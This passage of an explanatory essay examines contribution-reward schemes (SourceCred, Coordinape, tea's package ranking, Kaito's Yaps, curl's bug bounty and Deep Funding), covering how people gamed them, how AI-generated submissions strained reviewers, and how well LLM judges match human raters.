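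By October 2022, GovAlpha, the team that ran the scheme, was paying out 3,500 DAI a week, about a quarter of its spending in that currency. According to the digest *September 29* (nothsa, alec and Gordon, 2022), the team told members that its research had been inconclusive, that rewards might be making it harder to find useful posts among the noise, and that running the scheme took 10 to 20 hours of staff time a month. The team also said the scheme might make people more enthusiastic about governance, but its head thought the scheme wasn't worth the money.

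MakerDAO's *End DAI Funding For Sourcecred* (2022) proposed stopping payments after October and having GovAlpha look into other ways to reward participation. A three-day vote on the proposal began on 10 October. *Why SourceCred Failed* reports that MakerDAO ended the payments in 2022, though the software kept calculating scores.

Members of other forums had similar doubts. In *Responding to Christopher Conforti*, a member of the cryptocurrency project Bancor wrote that such rewards attract "impassioned and well-meaning spam". The member thought Bancor already had plenty of ideas but too few people with the skills to carry them out. A member of Radicle's forum didn't want likes to decide who received tokens, and preferred a human curator to pick out good posts. Someone proposed that Balancer, another finance project, avoid the problem by rewarding reactions instead of the number of posts,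 but a popular remark can still be less useful than a careful one that few people read.

### Why development stopped

On 28 March 2022 SourceCred announced that it was winding down. According to *Why SourceCred Failed*, the main reason SourceCred gave was that its members no longer had much interest in continuing. LaLonde and Benton mention that the project had lost its funding and couldn't pay developers. The two explanations are compatible, since people paid in Grain have less reason to stay if sponsors stop backing it, but it isn't clear whether members lost interest before or after the funding ended. Some communities kept using the software. Gitcoin's *SourceCred* (2026), an entry in a guide to funding methods, lists it as no longer actively maintained.

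LaLonde and Benton still thought the idea was worth pursuing. They report that several communities had distributed more than $2 million through the software, and that its scores had at least roughly matched what members found valuable. They also say engagement "reliably increases" when Cred determines payments, but MakerDAO's analysis supports only a weaker claim. After the early excitement, though, communities often grew frustrated. On forums and chat servers, the algorithm could reward and amplify bad social dynamics, and some contributions earned more than most members thought they should. LaLonde and Benton were seeking support for further work on SourceCred, so they had a reason to present its problems as fixable.

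They proposed giving communities fewer settings to adjust and perhaps limiting the scores to more structured work, such as code on GitHub, which people argue about less. That would probably reduce the rewards for chatter, but it would also exclude much of the support and outreach that was meant to earn credit under the manifesto. They also suggested using Cred as a rough first estimate to feed into other methods of judging reputation.

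### Coordinape

Some communities turned to Coordinape, in which members judge one another directly. According to Collective DAO Archives' *SourceCred and Coordinape Tool Comparison*, each member of a group, called a circle, receives a fixed number of GIVE tokens for a set period and allots them to other members based on what they contributed. Members are then paid in proportion to the tokens they receive. If five members each allot all of their 100 GIVE, someone who receives 150 gets 30 per cent of the money.

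Coordinape is a form of peer recognition, but its GIVE tokens, unlike barnstars, are limited and can determine pay. Lena could give Omar 40 GIVE for talking her through a difficult week, and nobody would have to enter the conversation in a graph or decide in advance what such conversations are worth. But members have to remember what everyone did, and they may favour their friends, as was also true at the Dazhai meetings in Chinese villages.

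MetaGame planned to keep SourceCred for newcomers and casual contributors, and considered adding Coordinape and stable pay for people who did more. The Token Engineering Commons, another online community, planned to combine SourceCred with Praise, a tool for thanking people by name. It described SourceCred's data as objective and Praise as subjective, although somebody still had to set SourceCred's weights.

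Collective DAO Archives recommends SourceCred for large communities, which give the algorithm more data, and Coordinape for smaller ones. A Coordinape circle can have more than 200 members, but in one that large most people would divide their GIVE among colleagues whose work they had never seen.

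## Payment schemes flooded by cheap submissions: tea, Kaito and curl

SourceCred mostly paid people who already belonged to a community. The tea protocol, Kaito's Yaps and the curl project's bug bounty offered money, or tokens that might become worth money, to anyone on the internet. Tea used a formula to decide who earned rewards, Kaito used an AI model for much of the judging, and curl had a team of seven people check reports.

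### How tea ranked packages

Programmers build most software from packages, reusable pieces of code downloaded from public registries. If an online shop uses someone else's package to format dates, the shop's software depends on that package. The person who maintains a package often earns nothing, even if thousands of programs depend on it.

Max Howell wrote Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, and made no money from it. He and Timothy Lewis then founded tea to pay maintainers in a new cryptocurrency. The company raised about $17 million from investors (Nesbitt, 2026, *what happened to tea*). A maintainer registered a package by adding a small file with their cryptocurrency wallet address. The protocol gave the package a score, called teaRank and modelled on PageRank, that rose with the number of other packages that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

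The company didn't publish the exact formula, but *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025) reports that it used a logarithmic scale and that tea distributed tokens daily in proportion to teaRank. As a simplified example, suppose a package's score is the base-10 logarithm of the number of packages that depend on it, so a useful package with 100 dependents scores 2. A token farmer registers 20 empty packages and runs a script that publishes 1,000 more, each listing all 20 as dependencies. Each of the 20 scores 3, for a total of 60, so the farmer earns thirty times as much as the useful package. The logarithm limits the gain from adding dependents to one package, but it makes registering many packages more profitable.

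The real formula gave some protection against this by limiting how much of its influence a package could pass on to its own dependencies, and tea also watched for changes in the number and depth of each package's dependents. But Wyss and colleagues point out that a farmer might avoid notice by publishing slowly, at the rate a real package gains users.

### The spam of 2024

On 21 February 2024, tea opened a trial version in which people earned points that were to become tokens at launch. Tea reported nearly 200,000 sign-ups in the first week.

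The wallet file was meant to show that whoever claimed a project controlled it, since only maintainers can add files. But anyone can send a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept a change. Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that records the cryptocurrency industry's failures, describes a flood of pull requests from people who had never contributed to the projects and wanted to add a file naming themselves as a "code owner". The blogging platform Ghost received many of them. Tumbleson (2024), a maintainer who had to deal with one such request, quotes Howell's apology. The company took down its instructional videos, which had used real projects, and Howell promised to check people's connection to a project before generating the file for them.

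Farmers could publish their own packages without anyone's permission. Nesbitt reports that the security firm Phylum saw the daily number of new packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, rise to more than seven times the normal level. Another firm, Sonatype, counted about 15,000 tea packages there. RubyGems, the Ruby registry, tightened its publishing limits and blocked the accounts responsible.

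Wyss and colleagues made a more thorough count, using their own copy of npm from 17 March 2025, with about 3.9 million packages. They found 50,953 packages with a tea wallet file and another 484,595 that depended on one of those. They classed a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week (which bots alone could produce), and either had a wallet file or depended on other spam. They then applied the test to other tea-related packages by the same authors. In total, they classed 207,101 packages as likely spam, including 98.6 per cent of those with a wallet file.

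This method would also flag an honest beginner's small package that nobody used, but there were probably few of these. When the researchers removed the flagged packages, the spike in publishing in early 2024 almost disappeared. The flagged packages came from 5,442 accounts, with about 38 packages per account, compared with about two per account for the other tea-related packages. Fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged packages had a unique arrangement of files, compared with 49 per cent of a random sample from npm.

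Nesbitt cites a higher estimate from August 2024, that tea farming accounted for about 70 per cent of the 890,000 packages published on npm in six months. That would be about 620,000 packages, three times as many as Wyss and colleagues found. Deletions are unlikely to explain the difference, because their copy of npm kept packages that the registry had since removed. The earlier estimate may have been based on a looser definition of spam.

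The spam did the most damage at the top of the ranking. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics* (Swierzy et al., 2025) inspected packages in tea's trial and found that most of those with the highest teaRanks were no longer on npm or had been replaced by a security placeholder.

### The 150,000 packages of late 2025

In November 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported finding more than 150,000 packages made to farm tea tokens. *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes how AWS researchers found them. On 24 October, they began using a new detection rule combined with AI. They looked for wallet files, minimal or copied code, predictable names, and packages that depended on one another in a circle. They kept finding more until 12 November.

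OSV's *Malicious code in tealoveness74 (npm)* (2025), a record of one of these packages, describes scripts that generated random Indonesian-themed names and published new packages under them. AWS called the pattern self-replicating, but the security firm Socket found ordinary automation and no sign that the packages spread by themselves.

AWS compared its total with Sonatype's 15,000 and concluded that the campaign had grown exponentially. That probably exaggerates the growth in 2025, because much of what AWS found may have been old spam that nobody had removed. Wyss and colleagues had already counted more than 200,000 packages by March, 94 per cent of them still on npm, and the security firm Endor Labs traced one group of 43,000 back nearly two years.

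The company halted rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. Howell said the protocol would slash farmers' rewards. But npm and the other registries, which had no relationship with tea, still had to store the packages, find them and take them down.

The token began public trading on an exchange in June 2026 and lost 75 per cent of its value in the first official hour. A week later, its price was 86 per cent below what buyers had paid in an earlier sale. Those buyers could all sell at once, and the exchange had only a small pool of money to absorb the sales, so the farming doesn't necessarily explain the collapse. Some people who had spent two years earning points said they weren't eligible for the promised free tokens. Farmers had produced hundreds of thousands of packages before they could sell the token, and without knowing whether they would ever receive it.

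### Kaito's AI scorer

An empty package could earn a high teaRank because the score depended on its links and not on what it did. Kaito, a company that analyses online discussion of cryptocurrency, tried to judge content as well. Users connected their X (formerly Twitter) accounts and earned points called Yaps for posting about cryptocurrency.

Kaito disclosed its criteria in general terms. BitPinas' *Crypto's New Money Printer* lists them as relevance to cryptocurrency, engagement weighted by reputation, and whether a post was insightful, original and focused. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* adds that an account's standing depended partly on how many influential accounts followed it. Lumiterra, an online game with its own Kaito leaderboard, told players that a large language model evaluated their posts, and that a post might earn nothing if its engagement fell below a threshold.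 None of these descriptions gives the threshold or the weight of each criterion.

Suppose a newcomer explains a serious flaw in a lending scheme, and 40 people with no influence like the post. If that engagement falls below the threshold, the post earns nothing, however good the explanation is. Lumiterra listed both low engagement and a poor rating from the model as possible reasons for a score of zero, so the newcomer couldn't tell which had applied. Keeping the details secret may have made the score harder to game, though secrecy hadn't stopped people from gaming teaRank. It also prevented anyone from checking whether the model rated posts well.

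The weighting by reputation favoured people who were already well known. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, led an early ranking until Changpeng Zhao of the exchange Binance overtook him. Their posts may have been the most informative, but nobody could tell from the score whether they ranked high for that reason or because they were famous. SourceCred's communities had similarly given more weight to likes from trusted members.

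Yaps were valuable because they could lead to tokens. Blockworks' *Crypto sentiment analytics platform Kaito AI prepares for token launch* reports that people with more points qualified for a larger share of the free KAITO tokens. ChainCatcher also lists weekly token rewards among the uses of Yaps.

Four Pillars' early analysis, *Moneyballing InfoFi*, described people posting AI-generated "good morning" and "good night" messages, tagging whichever reward programmes were running, and paying networks of accounts to engage with the posts. A competent model should give a greeting no credit for insight. Paid engagement is harder to detect, because a like looks the same whether or not someone bought it. That people tried these tactics doesn't show how well they worked, and Kaito may have filtered out many of the posts.

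But those posts were already on X by the time Kaito scored them. On 15 January 2026, X banned apps that reward users for posting. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed the apps for a great deal of AI-generated spam. Kaito then closed Yaps.

X itself pays some users according to the engagement their posts receive, which also gives them a reason to post AI-made replies in bulk. X banned other companies' payments but kept its own, though both could cause spam. Bier's explanation could still be right, since Kaito could have made the problem worse. But Bier gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much of the spam came from people seeking Yaps and how much from people seeking money from X.

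### Why curl stopped paying

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. It paid only after its security team had confirmed that the flaw was real, so an empty submission could earn nothing.

For years this worked well. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 confirmed flaws, an average of about $1,100 each. But only about 5 per cent of the reports received that year had turned out to be genuine, and about 20 per cent were what Stenberg called AI slop. The team suspected that AI had also written some of the other bad reports but couldn't be sure.

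*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, describes one such report, which included a fault in a function that didn't exist and a made-up record of a crash that didn't happen. A maintainer had to look for the function and try to reproduce the crash before rejecting the report.

Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw it confirms. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but some of the others had perhaps three hours a week.

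The reporter's side of the calculation is:

expected gain = chance of acceptance × reward − cost of submitting

If the reward is $1,100, a report with a 1 per cent chance of being right earns $11 on average. That may be worth five minutes with a chatbot, but not two days of studying curl's code. AI therefore made it worthwhile to send reports that were almost certainly wrong, even though the reward and the judges hadn't changed.

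The project had few ways to penalize bad reports. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowered people's reputation when curl rejected their claims, but they could escape this by opening a new account. Some people suggested charging a fee that curl would return if the report was good. With a reward of $1,100, a fee of about $58 would wipe out the expected gain of a reporter with a 5 per cent chance of being right, while one with a 15 per cent chance would still expect to gain. Stenberg thought a fee seemed hostile for an open project and would be a nuisance to manage. It also might not have deterred the many reporters who believed the chatbot had found something.

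Stenberg had the same doubt about ending the payments and worried about losing skilled researchers. But the bad reports kept increasing, and curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 to remove the temptation to send them.

### More reports without the money

At first the decision seemed to have worked. Later that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and some people may not have known where to send their reports. The team found GitHub's system unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards.

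Reports then arrived faster than ever. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at about double that of 2025. Nearly all the reports involved AI, but invented ones had almost disappeared. Between 15 and 16 per cent described real security flaws, slightly more than in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs.

Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that by May the team was receiving more than one report a day. At one a day, with 15 per cent valid, it would confirm about one real flaw a week. In the first half of 2025, when the project still paid for real flaws, two reports a week with 5 per cent valid would have produced one every ten weeks.

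Better reports didn't save the team time. Stenberg wrote in slides from October 2026 that an issue can take hours or days, and that higher-quality reports take longer because a maintainer has to decide whether a technically correct observation could actually harm anyone. He also quoted the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would have cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would have cost $36 to check. Contrast sells security tools, so it has some interest in making unfiltered scans look wasteful, but half an hour is a low estimate by curl's standards.

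The maintainers refused all security reports during July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes relief within days, as people got back to reviewing new features and improving the website. No emergency occurred that month, but one month is too short to show that missing a report is safe.

For a week in October, curl received about 10 new reports a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would start handling all but the most serious flaws in public, where more people could help. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before curl releases a fix. Stenberg accepted that risk for minor flaws because the main maintainers were close to their limit.

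Critics had told curl to ignore anything made with AI. Stenberg (2026) replied in *ignore the slop* that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. The remaining complaints were mostly about length and exaggeration. Reports ran to hundreds of lines, and in its vulnerability disclosure policy, curl now asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 reports from an AI scanning service run by Anthropic, which show how the exaggeration affects the count of valid reports. The curl team confirmed five as security flaws, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Overall, 11 per cent were valid as security reports, but 91 per cent had found something to fix. The team had recently become stricter about what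 it called a security flaw, so the 11 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 15 or 16 per cent in April.

The pressure hadn't eased by December 2026. In his weekly email of 5 December, Stenberg mentioned another 25 findings from the same service and said the team had put off dealing with them until after its next release.

### Payment and the cost of submitting

The three schemes failed at different points. Tea's formula gave high scores to packages with no function. Kaito's scorer may have been better, but no one outside the company could check, and X had to deal with the posts regardless of their scores. At curl, the judges rejected the invented reports, but reviewing them took more time than they had.

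Refusing to pay for bad submissions therefore solves only part of the problem. Even if curl's judges had never made a mistake, they would still have spent hours on each false report, and npm would still have had to delete any packages that farmers published in the hope of beating a perfect teaRank. Better scoring reduces the number of bad submissions only if people come to believe they have no chance of being paid for them.

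The spam on npm shows that a convertible reward can cause a flood of submissions without modern AI. The farmers' scripts picked names from word lists and published nearly empty packages. Programmers could have done this decades earlier, but they had little reason to until someone offered tokens for it. The burst of publishing in early 2024 coincided with the opening of tea's trial, and it is hard to think of another reason to publish thousands of such packages that depend on one another.

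AI mattered more at curl, where a report had to look convincing to a programmer. The bounty had run for years with a tolerable share of valid reports, but once chatbots made convincing text easy to produce, the same reward attracted mostly bad ones. The payment and the ease of producing such text together explain the trouble in 2025 better than either does alone.

It is less clear why the invented reports disappeared in 2026. Ending the bounty must have discouraged some people who only wanted money. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were also getting many good AI-assisted reports. Those projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying at the same time, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. If so, curl might have seen fewer invented reports even if it had kept the bounty, though the money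 would probably have brought in more reports to check.

Projects that don't pay have also had to limit submissions. Ruiz (*Stay away from my trash!*, 2026) announced that tldraw, a drawing software project, would automatically close pull requests from outsiders because it was receiving so many poor AI-generated ones. Ruiz also writes code with AI and didn't object to AI code as such. A month later, GitHub (*Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, 2026) introduced settings that let any project limit pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off. Contributors may still want something in return, such as a busier GitHub profile to show an employer, so these cases don't show what would happen with no reward at all.

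Restrictions can also keep out people a project would want. In 2026, curl accepted code from more first-time authors than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks many had the confidence to try because AI helped them. A rule like tldraw's would have turned them away. Stenberg explained in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that curl instead limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This hardly affects a newcomer with one good fix, but it makes someone who generates fifty wait for the maintainers to deal with the first two.

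## Deep Funding: AI-proposed weights checked by human jurors

curl's security team had to check every report it received, and it ran out of time. Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source projects behind Ethereum, asks people to judge only a sample. Anyone can enter a model that proposes a share for every project. Jurors compare some of the projects in pairs, and the organisers prefer the models whose shares best match the jurors' answers.

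Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, funded the first competition, which began in late 2024. According to *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, a post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, about $170,000 was for software projects and $30,000 for the people who built models. The competition covered 34 main projects and the packages they depended on, about 4,300 repositories (online folders of code) in all. Deep Funding's *SCALING HIGH QUALITY HUMAN JUDGEMENT* set entrants a goal of 15,000 weights. One person spending two minutes on each weight would need 500 hours to judge them all.

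The post compares the method to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but time for only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the teacher adopts the grades of whichever model came closest to the teacher's own on the 100. The people who enter models don't know which 100 the teacher graded, so they have to do well on all of them.

### Turning ratios into shares

A juror sees two projects, picks the more valuable one and states how many times more valuable it is. The answers of different jurors rarely fit together, so the organisers need a rule for finding the shares that fit them best. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe the contest's rule as squared error on logarithms. A contestant, duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, spells it out. If a juror says that B is worth r times A, the error is:

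(ln(weight of B) − ln(weight of A) − ln r)²

The best weights have the smallest average error over all the comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, "four times as valuable" and "a quarter as valuable" are equally far from "equally valuable", so the result doesn't depend on which project the juror saw first.

Suppose one juror says that B is worth 2 times A, another that C is worth 3 times B, and a third that C is worth 4 times A. The first two answers together make C worth 6 times A, which contradicts the third. Set A's weight at 1, so that its logarithm is 0, and let b and c be the logarithms of the other two weights. The total error is then:

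(b − ln 2)² + (c − b − ln 3)² + (c − ln 4)²

At the minimum, a small change in b or c makes no difference to the total, which gives two equations:

2b − c = ln 2 − ln 3

2c − b = ln 3 + ln 4

The solution is b = 0.558 and c = 1.521. Undoing the logarithms gives weights of about 1 : 1.75 : 4.58, so A receives 14 per cent of the money, B 24 per cent and C 62 per cent.

| Comparison | Juror's ratio | Fitted ratio |
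|---|---|---|
| B to A | 2 | 1.75 |
| C to B | 3 | 2.62 |
| C to A | 4 | 4.58 |

The answers are inconsistent by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). The method spreads this inconsistency evenly, so each juror's ratio differs from the fitted one by a factor of 1.14, the cube root of 1.5.

Squaring the errors gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a fourth juror says that C is worth 999 times A, C's share jumps from 62 to 87 per cent. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' voting app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that a real juror rated Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it.

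For a later version, the organisers chose Huber loss, which squares small errors but makes the penalty for large ones grow only in proportion to their size. With the cutoff between small and large errors set at 1 on the logarithmic scale (a value chosen here for illustration), the fourth juror raises C's share to 72 per cent instead of 87.

### How far the jurors agreed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) looks at the pairs that exactly two jurors had judged. For the main projects, the two jurors picked the same winner in 38 of 60 pairs (63 per cent). Jurors choosing at random would have agreed on about 30 pairs, and on 38 or more roughly one time in forty. For the packages those projects depend on, jurors agreed on 25 of 28 pairs (89 per cent). These comparisons were easier because they could pair a critical package with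 a minor utility.

The analysis also found that jurors who thought for longer didn't give noticeably different answers. Its author, who had helped design the voting process, concluded that organisers should encourage more and faster decisions. The data can't show whether faster decisions are as good, since nobody knows which answers were right.

The organisers went on collecting comparisons of 45 main projects for a trial run in late 2025, and had about 630 from 40 or so jurors by the end. Many of these are probably from the earlier set, so the two sets aren't independent evidence. Gasquez's *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* analysed the 407 comparisons that contestants could see. Most pairs had been judged by only one juror. Where two or more had judged a pair, they were unanimous about which project was better 58 per cent of the time. No juror was inconsistent about order, for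 example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But some gave ratios that didn't multiply out consistently, and jurors who agreed on the better project often disagreed substantially about how much better it was.

In duemelin's entry, even the best-fitting weights for 374 comparisons left an average squared error of 4.22, which gives an idea of the size of that disagreement. The square root is about 2.05, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 8, compared with 1.14 in the example above. A few extreme ratios probably account for much of this error.

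One juror had far more influence than the rest. When Gasquez left out that juror's 17 comparisons, the projects' weights changed by an average of 34 per cent. Leaving out any other juror changed them by less than 6 per cent, even though some had made more comparisons.

Niemerg thinks jurors exaggerated. The median ratio they stated was 5, but the median ratio between projects in the best-fitting weights was 1.8. However, disagreement between jurors could produce such a gap by itself. If two jurors say A is worth 5 times B and a third says B is worth 5 times A, the best fit makes A worth 1.7 times B, even if all three meant exactly what they said.

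### Language models that matched the jurors

Gasquez was also one of the most successful contestants. His system, Arbitron, had nine language models that could search the web and look at GitHub compare pairs of projects. He turned their 612 comparisons into weights with the same formula used for the jurors' answers. This entry held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jurors' answers, and adding them didn't improve its score.

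The result suggests that the jurors' choices weren't arbitrary, since models could partly predict those choices without having seen them. But it doesn't show that the jurors were right, because jurors and language models may both favour projects that people write about a lot. First place also shows only that an entry did better than the others.

Simpler methods did almost as well. According to Gasquez, fitting weights directly to the published comparisons would have been enough to place in the top three. A team that joined with five hours left did roughly that, also using answers from the public test set, and was surprised to find itself in first place. A neural network that treated the comparisons as a graph reached the provisional top ten but earned no points on the final, hidden comparisons.

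Direct fitting can't replace a model in the full scheme, because it can't assign a weight to a project that no juror has compared, and jurors haven't compared most of the thousands of dependencies. But the trial didn't test the models on this harder task, since the jurors' comparisons already covered the 45 projects. A better test would have been to hide every comparison involving a subset of the projects, then check how well each model placed that subset.

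The trial seems to have distributed very little money. Drips, a service that splits donations among software projects, used Arbitron's weights for a list that anyone could donate to. Drips' page for the list, *Ethereum Deep Funding*, shows gifts of 5 USDC (a digital token worth a dollar) and 5 CRV (another token). It is unclear whether the projects have received Buterin's $170,000.

### Dividing $350,000

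The next round has much more funding. Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software, approved $350,000 for Deep Funding to divide in its 24th round, GG24. The operators' status update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, calls this the first use of the method to distribute money. The winning model from the trial picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the operators removed 27 of those because they were inactive or didn't count as infrastructure. The remaining 53, 44 projects from the trial, and Deep Funding's own repository, which the operators added by hand, made a total of 98.

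Traders set each project's share of the funding in this round. They buy a project's tokens if they think the jurors will value it more than the current price implies, and they profit if they are right. A separate market sets each project's "originality", the proportion of its funding that it keeps rather than passes on to the software it depends on. If the markets gave go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum, a weight of 10 per cent and an originality of 80 per cent, go-ethereum would keep $28,000 of its $35,000 and its dependencies would share the other $7,000.

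One of the trial's reviewers objected that a project could buy its own tokens to raise its funding. The operators reply that the project would lose money to better-informed traders, but the extra funding could be worth more than that loss. Suppose that, just before the market closes, a project raises its share from 1 to 2 per cent by buying 100,000 tokens at an average of 1.5 cents. If the jurors' answers later make each token worth 1 cent, the project loses $500 on the tokens and gains $3,500 in funding. Other traders could prevent this by selling, if they had enough time and money. At the time of the update, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades. Yeung and colleagues had proposed a stronger safeguard, in which jurors would check any market that looked manipulated and could override its price.

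But jurors are hard to find. The update reports about 500 judgments from 50 people. Niemerg counts about 50 logins and only about 20 people who finished, even though Buterin had shared the launch announcement. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally, and almost all the judgments about dependencies came from sessions in which an organiser met or called a project's maintainers. Three people then decide which judgments have good enough reasons to count.

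Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software well, but these jurors would gain if their rivals received low ratings.

The operators planned to publish the judgments and settle the shares after Gitcoin's following round, so the update contains no final payouts.

### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

Buterin's idea is to use AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. People make a small number of careful judgments, and AI extends them to far more decisions than people could make themselves. The Ethereum Foundation post also argues that if an organisation relies on a single AI model, everyone affected by its decisions has to lobby whoever controls it. In an open contest, anyone who dislikes the current model can enter a better one. Deep Funding lets people propose rival weights and uses the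 jurors' answers to decide between them, whereas SourceCred's communities had to agree on weights among themselves.

Somebody still has to choose the formula that compares the models with the jurors, and the choice can affect who gets a lot of money. Gasquez's project notes, *Deep Funding*, report that under Huber loss, the repository of Ethereum's proposed standards (EIPs) got 30 per cent of the total weight, which jurors didn't find reasonable. It got 17 per cent in duemelin's least-squares fit. The two calculations may have used different comparisons, so the formula might not explain the whole difference. With $350,000 to divide, 13 percentage points would be worth about $46,000.

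Another problem, according to the notes, is that nobody has defined success. A model can match the jurors perfectly and still lead to funding the wrong projects. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* suggests giving funders three lists, one each from the jurors, the best model and the market, and letting them choose the one closest to their own preferences. Funders could then avoid an absurd result, but they would also regain much of the discretion that the contest was supposed to remove.

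### Jurors who see the AI's answer first

Few people know 98 software projects well enough to judge them, and several jurors told Niemerg that they felt anxious when the app asked them to pick the most valuable ones. Niemerg therefore let jurors skip comparisons and added AI-written summaries of every project, which one juror called the best part of the app.

These summaries weren't neutral, however. To stop the language model from writing advertisements, Niemerg told it where each project ranked in a set of weights by Gasquez and asked for a description to match. Beside each pair, the app also showed a winner and ratio recommended by a language model, which was told to depart from Gasquez's weights less than 10 per cent of the time. For dependencies, maintainers saw a table already filled in with AI-generated weights. They typically changed four to seven entries, though the list could contain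 dozens.

This makes the jurors a weaker check on the models. If a maintainer leaves most of a table as it was, a model that copies the table will score well whether or not the original weights were good. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant reports that the best strategy was to stay close to the starting weights. The contestant also changed projects' weights to see which ones affected the leaderboard score, so contestants can sometimes find out which projects the jurors have evaluated.

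Niemerg wanted the suggestions to give jurors a point of reference that they could reject, and some did. One maintainer argued that a dependency deserved more weight because of its role in future work that the AI had no information about. Without the table, maintainers had faced long lists of mostly irrelevant packages, and the earlier app had collected little useful data. The organisers could measure the influence of the suggestions by hiding them from a random half of the jurors and comparing the two groups' answers.

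### Biases that traders can predict

Another objection is that a model which predicts jurors well must also predict their mistakes. Suppose a project deserves 10 per cent of the money, but jurors will probably give it 14. A trader who expects this will keep buying until the price reaches 14 per cent.

Yeung and colleagues answer that the organisers can keep the jurors' identities secret. Traders who don't know the jurors' biases have no better strategy than betting on what the project deserves, and the market averages out the noise in individual judgments. This works for personal quirks, such as one juror's fondness for a particular programming language, but not for a bias that most Ethereum developers share, because traders can expect it from any jury drawn from that community. They can also study the trial's comparisons, which the organisers have published.

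### What "five times as valuable" means

A more basic problem is that jurors may mean different things by the same ratio. The EIPs repository contains written standards, while go-ethereum is a program that implements them. Ethereum would be in serious trouble without either, so a juror who says one is worth five times the other could be thinking of the work that went into it, how many people use it or how hard it would be to replace. Each of these could give a different ratio, as they could in the village where one member nursed a neighbour and another mended a roof. Niemerg's instructions to the AI that weighed dependencies listed five such considerations, including how much would break if the package disappeared.

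Defenders of pairwise comparison say it is at least easier for jurors than the alternatives. A juror who can't say what percentage of $350,000 a project deserves may still be able to say which of two projects matters more. *The Pairwise Paradigm* recommends the method for groups whose members have little attention to spare.

Gasquez would go further and ask jurors only which project is better. The organisers would then need another way to decide how far apart the shares should be. One of his suggestions is to fix the shares in advance by Zipf's law, under which second place gets half as much as first and third place gets a third as much. In the example with A, B and C, this would give C 55 per cent, B 27 per cent and A 18 per cent. No juror could distort the shares by typing 999, but C would get 55 per cent whether it was slightly better than B or a hundred times better.

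The GG24 operators kept the ratios because they feared that money would otherwise spread too evenly and reward projects for splitting their code into several repositories. But splitting can hurt a project under the current rules. Grow the Pie, which publishes statistics about Ethereum, keeps its code in three repositories, and none was good enough on its own to qualify.

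## How well AI models judge human contributions

Deep Funding's organisers chose between models by how closely each model's judgments matched those of human jurors. Researchers have run similar tests on code, student essays, conference papers and forum answers. The results depend heavily on the model, the task and whose judgment counts as correct.

### Code changes

Programmers usually add a short message to each change they save, saying what they changed and why. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 such messages. Six volunteers had scored each message from 0 to 4 for how well it described the change, and again for how well it explained the reason. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly and around 0 when they match no better than chance. As a benchmark, they compared each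 volunteer's scores with the median of the other five.

The volunteers' agreement with one another on describing the change was 0.65 by this method, and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.41. The gap was smaller on explaining the reason, at 0.78 for the volunteers and 0.75 for GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all agreed with the volunteers more than GPT-4 did on the first question (0.45 to 0.54) but less on the second (0.60 to 0.64). They may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers reused the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4.

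*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares how people and a model judged patches, or proposed code fixes. The human raters were unanimous on 81 of 115 patches. They disagreed about nine because the patch changed more than the problem required. The model differed from the raters' eventual consensus on 25 patches, nine of them because of the same issue. Tidying nearby code while fixing a bug may help, or it may make the fix harder to review.

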